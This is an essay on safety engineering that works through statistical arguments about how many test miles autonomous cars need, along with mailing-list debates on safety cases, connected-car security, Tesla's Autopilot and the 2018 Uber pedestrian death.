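Let C be the claim that the detector sees trapped vehicles in all weathers, and let E be a perfect score in a series of trials. Suppose a good detector would get a perfect score with probability 0.99. If the trials all take place in clear weather, a detector that fails in fog might also get one with probability 0.95. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.04 and its natural logarithm about 0.04, so E is almost no evidence for C. If the trials include fog and the bad detector's chance falls to 0.05, the ratio is about 20 and the logarithm about 3, which makes E much stronger evidence, although an advocate could report both scores with equal confidence.

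Bloomfield and Rushby don't make the challenge as independent as Squair wanted. Developers can write the defeaters themselves, though a project can add outside reviewers to the method. Refuted defeaters usually stay hidden unless a reader asks to see them, so a hurried reader could see the same tidy argument tree as before.

Bloomfield and Rushby presented these ideas in November 2024 at a UK AI Safety Institute conference on safety frameworks for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Omissions are an especially serious problem for these models because the developer often doesn't know what others will use them for, and so can't list the hazards of each use. They also found that the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies made in 2024, concentrate on existential risks from malicious users of future systems. They list other harms that don't require a malicious user, including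 unemployment, poor work by systems that are only fairly good, and declining trust in institutions. They wanted developers to analyse a range of representative applications as well as the worst cases, and to seek contrary evidence. In their view, current methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby report no experiment on whether defeaters help reviewers notice what a safety case leaves out. Researchers could adapt the 1978 design to test this by removing a known hazard from a safety case, asking one group of engineers to decide whether to approve the system and another to argue that it is unsafe, and counting how many in each group notice the omission.

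## His views on autonomous vehicles and AI since 2016

In April 2016 members of the mailing list again discussed how much failure-free running proves, this time for self-driving cars. One of them had posted a report by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, on how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Squair thought a short trial would satisfy him, which is surprising because he usually finds other people's evidence too weak.

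### A couple of months on the road

The report's benchmark was the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a test fleet kills nobody. The arithmetic is then the same as in the "proven in use" debate, with λ as the fleet's true rate of deaths per mile and *n* as the miles it drives. Setting λ to the human rate gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers:

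n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Strigini (2021) reports RAND's calculation that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people. If their true rate is 20% below the human rate λ₀, the distance is roughly

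n = z²λ / (λ₀ − λ)²

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. This comes to about five billion miles, or some 225 years for the same fleet. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also gives 225 years but puts the distance at 500 billion miles, a hundred times too far for a fleet of that size.

Peter Bishop of the consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead, because seat belts and air bags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. He read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Martyn Thomas added that the cars would have to face the same conditions as the human drivers in the comparison, and equally often. Squair agreed that the calculation involved "a bunch of assumptions", but said he would personally be comfortable after "a couple of months of realistic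 road trials". He explained that he didn't see the value that others might in trials of many millions of trips.

So he was replying to a proposal about crashes, and describing his own comfort rather than a standard for approval. He didn't give a fleet size, so the table below assumes 100 cars for two months, first at Bishop's pace and then at RAND's, with the cars never stopping. It uses RAND's rates for human drivers, which are 77 reported injuries and an estimated 382 crashes per 100 million miles.

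| Two months with 100 cars | Bishop's pace | RAND's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 167,000 | 3.65 million |
| Deaths expected at the human rate | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Reported injuries expected at the human rate | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| Crashes expected at the human rate | 0.6 | 14 |
| Upper 95% limit on deaths per 100 million miles, if nobody dies | 1,800 | 82 |

Even at RAND's pace, a trial without a death could not rule out that the cars were 75 times as deadly as human drivers. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a two-in-three chance of finishing without a death. Crashes are more informative. If the non-stop fleet had only three crashes, an engineer could be confident that its crash rate was below human drivers' rate. At Bishop's pace, however, a fleet no better than human drivers would finish without a crash about half the time.

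Short trials are also good at exposing common faults. A fault that appears once every 50,000 miles on average has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 167,000 miles. Squair may have had this in mind, since the remark fits his 2013 argument that more hours in an unchanged setting add little. Two months of night driving, heavy rain, roadworks and school traffic could well expose more faults than years in one sunny suburb. But rare combinations of conditions also cause deaths, and two months is too short to encounter many of them.

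Ricque gave an example of a fault that no trial would find. If a programmer forgets that 2100 isn't a leap year, the error will stay hidden throughout the century, however many cars are on the road. He wanted engineers to look for such faults directly. Strigini likewise concluded that engineers need to consider all the evidence they have before a car starts driving, and that even this may not be enough. Two months could be a reasonable final check after that work, especially if it included the hostile review Squair had demanded of safety cases, but Squair didn't mention such a review here.

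Alvery Grazebrook, who worked at Airbus, asked whether realistic trials would put the public at just as much risk as a carefully monitored release. Mike Ellims, who often wrote about cars in these threads, replied that developers can learn only so much on a closed track. He suggested four requirements for approval: a regulator's evaluation of the design, tests of specific driving skills, black-box recorders, and continued data collection from the whole fleet. The road trial would then be one source of evidence among several, and the fleet data would provide more evidence after the trial ended.

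### Formal proof and learned behaviour

Thomas then asked whether engineers would recertify the cars after every software change or accept the "huge attack surface" of a connected fleet, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in. Squair saw this as part of a wider problem with the Internet of Things, the everyday devices that connect to networks. He called the problem "software crisis #3" and thought it was a solid economic argument for using formal methods on an industrial scale, if there ever was one.

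Ellims wondered how anyone could apply a proof to a machine-learning system. A proof might show that the learning algorithm meets its specification, but not that the system has learned the right response to every situation. Ellims expected to need some kind of statistical approach for that, and conceded that finding one was a major problem.

Squair apologised for being unclear and said he had meant the security of cars whose software people can monitor and modify remotely, not the learning component. He reasoned, with some admitted "hand waving", that a large proportion of attacks use bugs in communication protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages, so the logical response was to prove the protocols correct.

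His narrower claim holds despite Ellims's objection. An engineer can state exactly when a car should accept a software update: the message must carry the manufacturer's valid digital signature, and the car must be stationary. A proof can then cover every possible message. No one has a comparably exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, so a vision system has no equally exact specification to be proved against. But the narrower claim does not solve the RAND problem, because a car with a perfect protocol can still fail to detect someone crossing the road.

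Ellims replied that designers already assumed the connection was unsafe and checked messages at both ends. The weakness was often inside the car, where some manufacturers hadn't properly separated Bluetooth from the CAN bus, the network that links the control units. An attacker who took over the entertainment system might then be able to impersonate other units.

In answer, Squair pointed to the LANGSEC community, which he said wanted at a minimum to "refactor Postel's principle". Jon Postel, one of the internet's early engineers, advised programmers to make their programs conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This helped slightly different programs communicate, but it also encouraged programmers to write software that guesses at the meaning of malformed messages, which an attacker can exploit. For example, a message might declare a length of 200 bytes but contain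 only 20. A program that does not check the declared length will also read the next 180 bytes in its memory.

LANGSEC, short for language-theoretic security, treats all valid inputs as a formal language with an exact grammar. Before any other code acts on a message, the program checks the whole message against the grammar and rejects it if it doesn't fit. Designers have to keep the grammar simple, because if it is too complicated, no program can always decide whether a message is valid.

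This would stop the message with the false length, but it wouldn't by itself stop a hijacked entertainment system from sending a well-formed command to the brakes. To prevent that, the designers also have to decide which units may command the brakes and enforce that decision.

### Tesla's Autopilot

That July the list argued about the first death of a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Les Chambers was appalled that Tesla said the system was in a "public beta phase", a term for software that users try out before it is finished. Squair (2016) was calmer in *a public beta phase*. He thought the name "autopilot" was probably a mistake but "beta" was probably a good idea, because it might make drivers more careful. He compared the word to a "big virtual spike" in the centre of the steering wheel, a joke based on risk homeostasis, the theory that people take more risks when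 they feel safer.

Six days later Squair described the dispute as a conflict between two views of risk. He thought an individual could reasonably worry about whether Tesla was being diligent, but that for society such technologies reduced the overall death rate and were therefore a qualified good. He compared them to smoke detectors, which nobody bans even though they sometimes fail. He offered no figures for cars. Ellims had pointed out that 32,675 people died on American roads in 2014, so halving the rate would save about 16,000 lives a year, but the halving was hypothetical.

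Squair didn't want to let Tesla "off the hook" either. Aviation had already shown how profoundly things can change when a machine takes over an operator's tasks and leaves the operator to supervise. Railways had had mostly bad experiences with vigilance systems, which check that a driver is alert, for example by making the driver press a button regularly. A drowsy driver may learn to press the button out of habit.

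He proposed finding the "small cadre" of reckless users and withdrawing their access to Autopilot through a software update. This might stop a driver who climbs into the back seat, but it does little about ordinary drivers who gradually pay less attention, which is the danger the aviation and rail examples suggest. It also depends on the kind of remote access to cars that had worried him in April.

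The message linked to a Critical Uncertainties post of 2 July 2016 about Autopilot and "automation surprises", the field's term for an automatic system doing something its operator didn't expect. The post shows that the blog had covered the subject by then, but one post isn't enough to show that its focus had shifted towards AI. In his list messages of 2016 and 2018, Squair discussed AI in the context of driving cars and didn't raise AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

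### The Uber death

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator on board supervising. After seeing footage from inside the car, Squair (2018) wrote in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* that the operator was obviously distracted. He added that Thomas had predicted this in a lecture, and had also predicted that human drivers would bully AI on the road.

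Another member, Michael Jackson, thought that supervising such a car was harder than teaching a learner in a car with dual controls, because the supervisor can't even tell the software to slow down. Ladkin mentioned Woods and Sarter's study of pilots flying the highly automated Airbus A320. When something odd happened, the crews generally tried to debug the automation instead of taking control.

Squair concluded that if a court decided the operator was only supervising, Uber would be liable for a method of supervision that "demonstrably doesn't work", which it could reasonably have known. If the court blamed the operator alone, he argued, Uber would still be responsible for someone working on its behalf. Documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board, described in Schneier's *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident*, indicate that the operator had probably been watching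 streaming video, which supports his point about distraction. But they also show that the car couldn't recognise all pedestrians, so better supervision would have addressed only part of the problem.

Bishop wondered how self-driving cars now compared with human drivers in deaths per mile. Brian Smith of NASA took the 485,000 miles that driverless cars had driven in California in 2017, assumed the death had happened there, and got a rate roughly 200 times the human one. Smith doubted the result because it depended on a single death, but the 95% interval around it, about 5 to 1,150 deaths per 100 million miles, is still entirely above the human rate of 1.18. The mileage is a bigger problem because it omits Arizona, where the death happened, and every earlier year. If the cars had driven five million miles in all, the interval would be about 0.5 to 111, which includes the human rate.

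Smith proposed measuring how often the operator has to take over for safety, which would produce more data. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had recorded 63 such events in 352,000 miles in California, or one every 5,600 miles. At that rate, two months of driving by Bishop's 100 cars would yield about 30 events, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40%. The figure is still hard to interpret, since a nervous operator takes over more often than a complacent one. Smith also noted that Waymo had moved most of its testing to Arizona, where the weather was better.

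On 25 March Squair questioned the claim that robot cars are safer, which was close to one he had made himself in 2016. He complained that people who made it neglected two other possible outcomes, in which the total accident rate rises or stays the same. He argued that new technologies become safer with experience, but that at some point further improvement costs more than it is worth. He asked why anyone should expect the cars to be better than human drivers by then.

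He had no data on where that point would come, so his argument is a reason for doubt, not a forecast. The law could shift that point, because a manufacturer that pays heavily for each death has reason to keep improving its cars. In April 2016 Squair had imagined an act that would encourage the technology, require insurance and cap liability. Ladkin objected that legislation already dealt with liability, and that any new law would have to fit centuries of cases. If Squair's 2018 argument is right, a low cap could leave the cars less safe by making the next improvement less worthwhile to manufacturers.

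Squair also warned of confounding factors. Thomas had asked in 2016 whether anyone was studying total accidents as well as those of autonomous vehicles. If the cars were 20% safer per mile but people travelled 30% further because they no longer had to drive, deaths would still rise by 4%.

### Larger fleets

Crash records have been hard to compare from the start. According to RAND, Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015. The 95% interval is about 420 to 1,510 crashes per 100 million miles, which is above the estimated human rate of 382. But a company testing its cars probably records small bumps that other drivers never report. RAND also cites a 2016 comparison by Blanco and colleagues. They found that Google's fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but they could draw no conclusions about injuries or deaths.

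The RAND report came up again on the mailing list in December 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, after Ladkin shared it and asked for comments. One member didn't think its questions or calculations were dated. Another asked why it assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles of one RAND calculation in 14 years instead of 400. At that rate, it would pass 275 million miles in a little over five months.

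Both members have a point. The formula is as good as it was in 2016, but a large commercial fleet can collect in months the miles that would take a test fleet a decade. However, it can do so only after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk. The software may also change several times while the miles accumulate, so some of them would come from versions no longer in use.

Comparing a fleet's safety with that of human drivers should take fewer miles for injuries than for deaths. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles with no deaths and 40 reported injuries. The upper limit on its death rate is still about 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human benchmark. But the interval for its injury rate is 29 to 54, well below the human figure of 77. If the roads, weather and reporting are comparable, this would be strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people, but it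 would remain unclear whether they kill fewer.

People also disagree about how much of this evidence the public should help to produce. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared them to a treatment so effective that doctors stop the trial early. He contrasts this with the view of a writer with a forthcoming book, who thinks a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. The second comparison is weak on statistics, since a drug trial compares deaths in two groups and patients may die in both. It is stronger on consent, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, haven't agreed to take part.

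Other engineers are looking for evidence they can gather without waiting for crashes. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, a 2025 talk, Dietterich proposed collecting data for specific scenarios and detecting anomalies, near misses and conditions a system's designers hadn't planned for. A two-month trial could record many near misses even if nobody crashed, though engineers would still have to establish how well near misses predict deaths.
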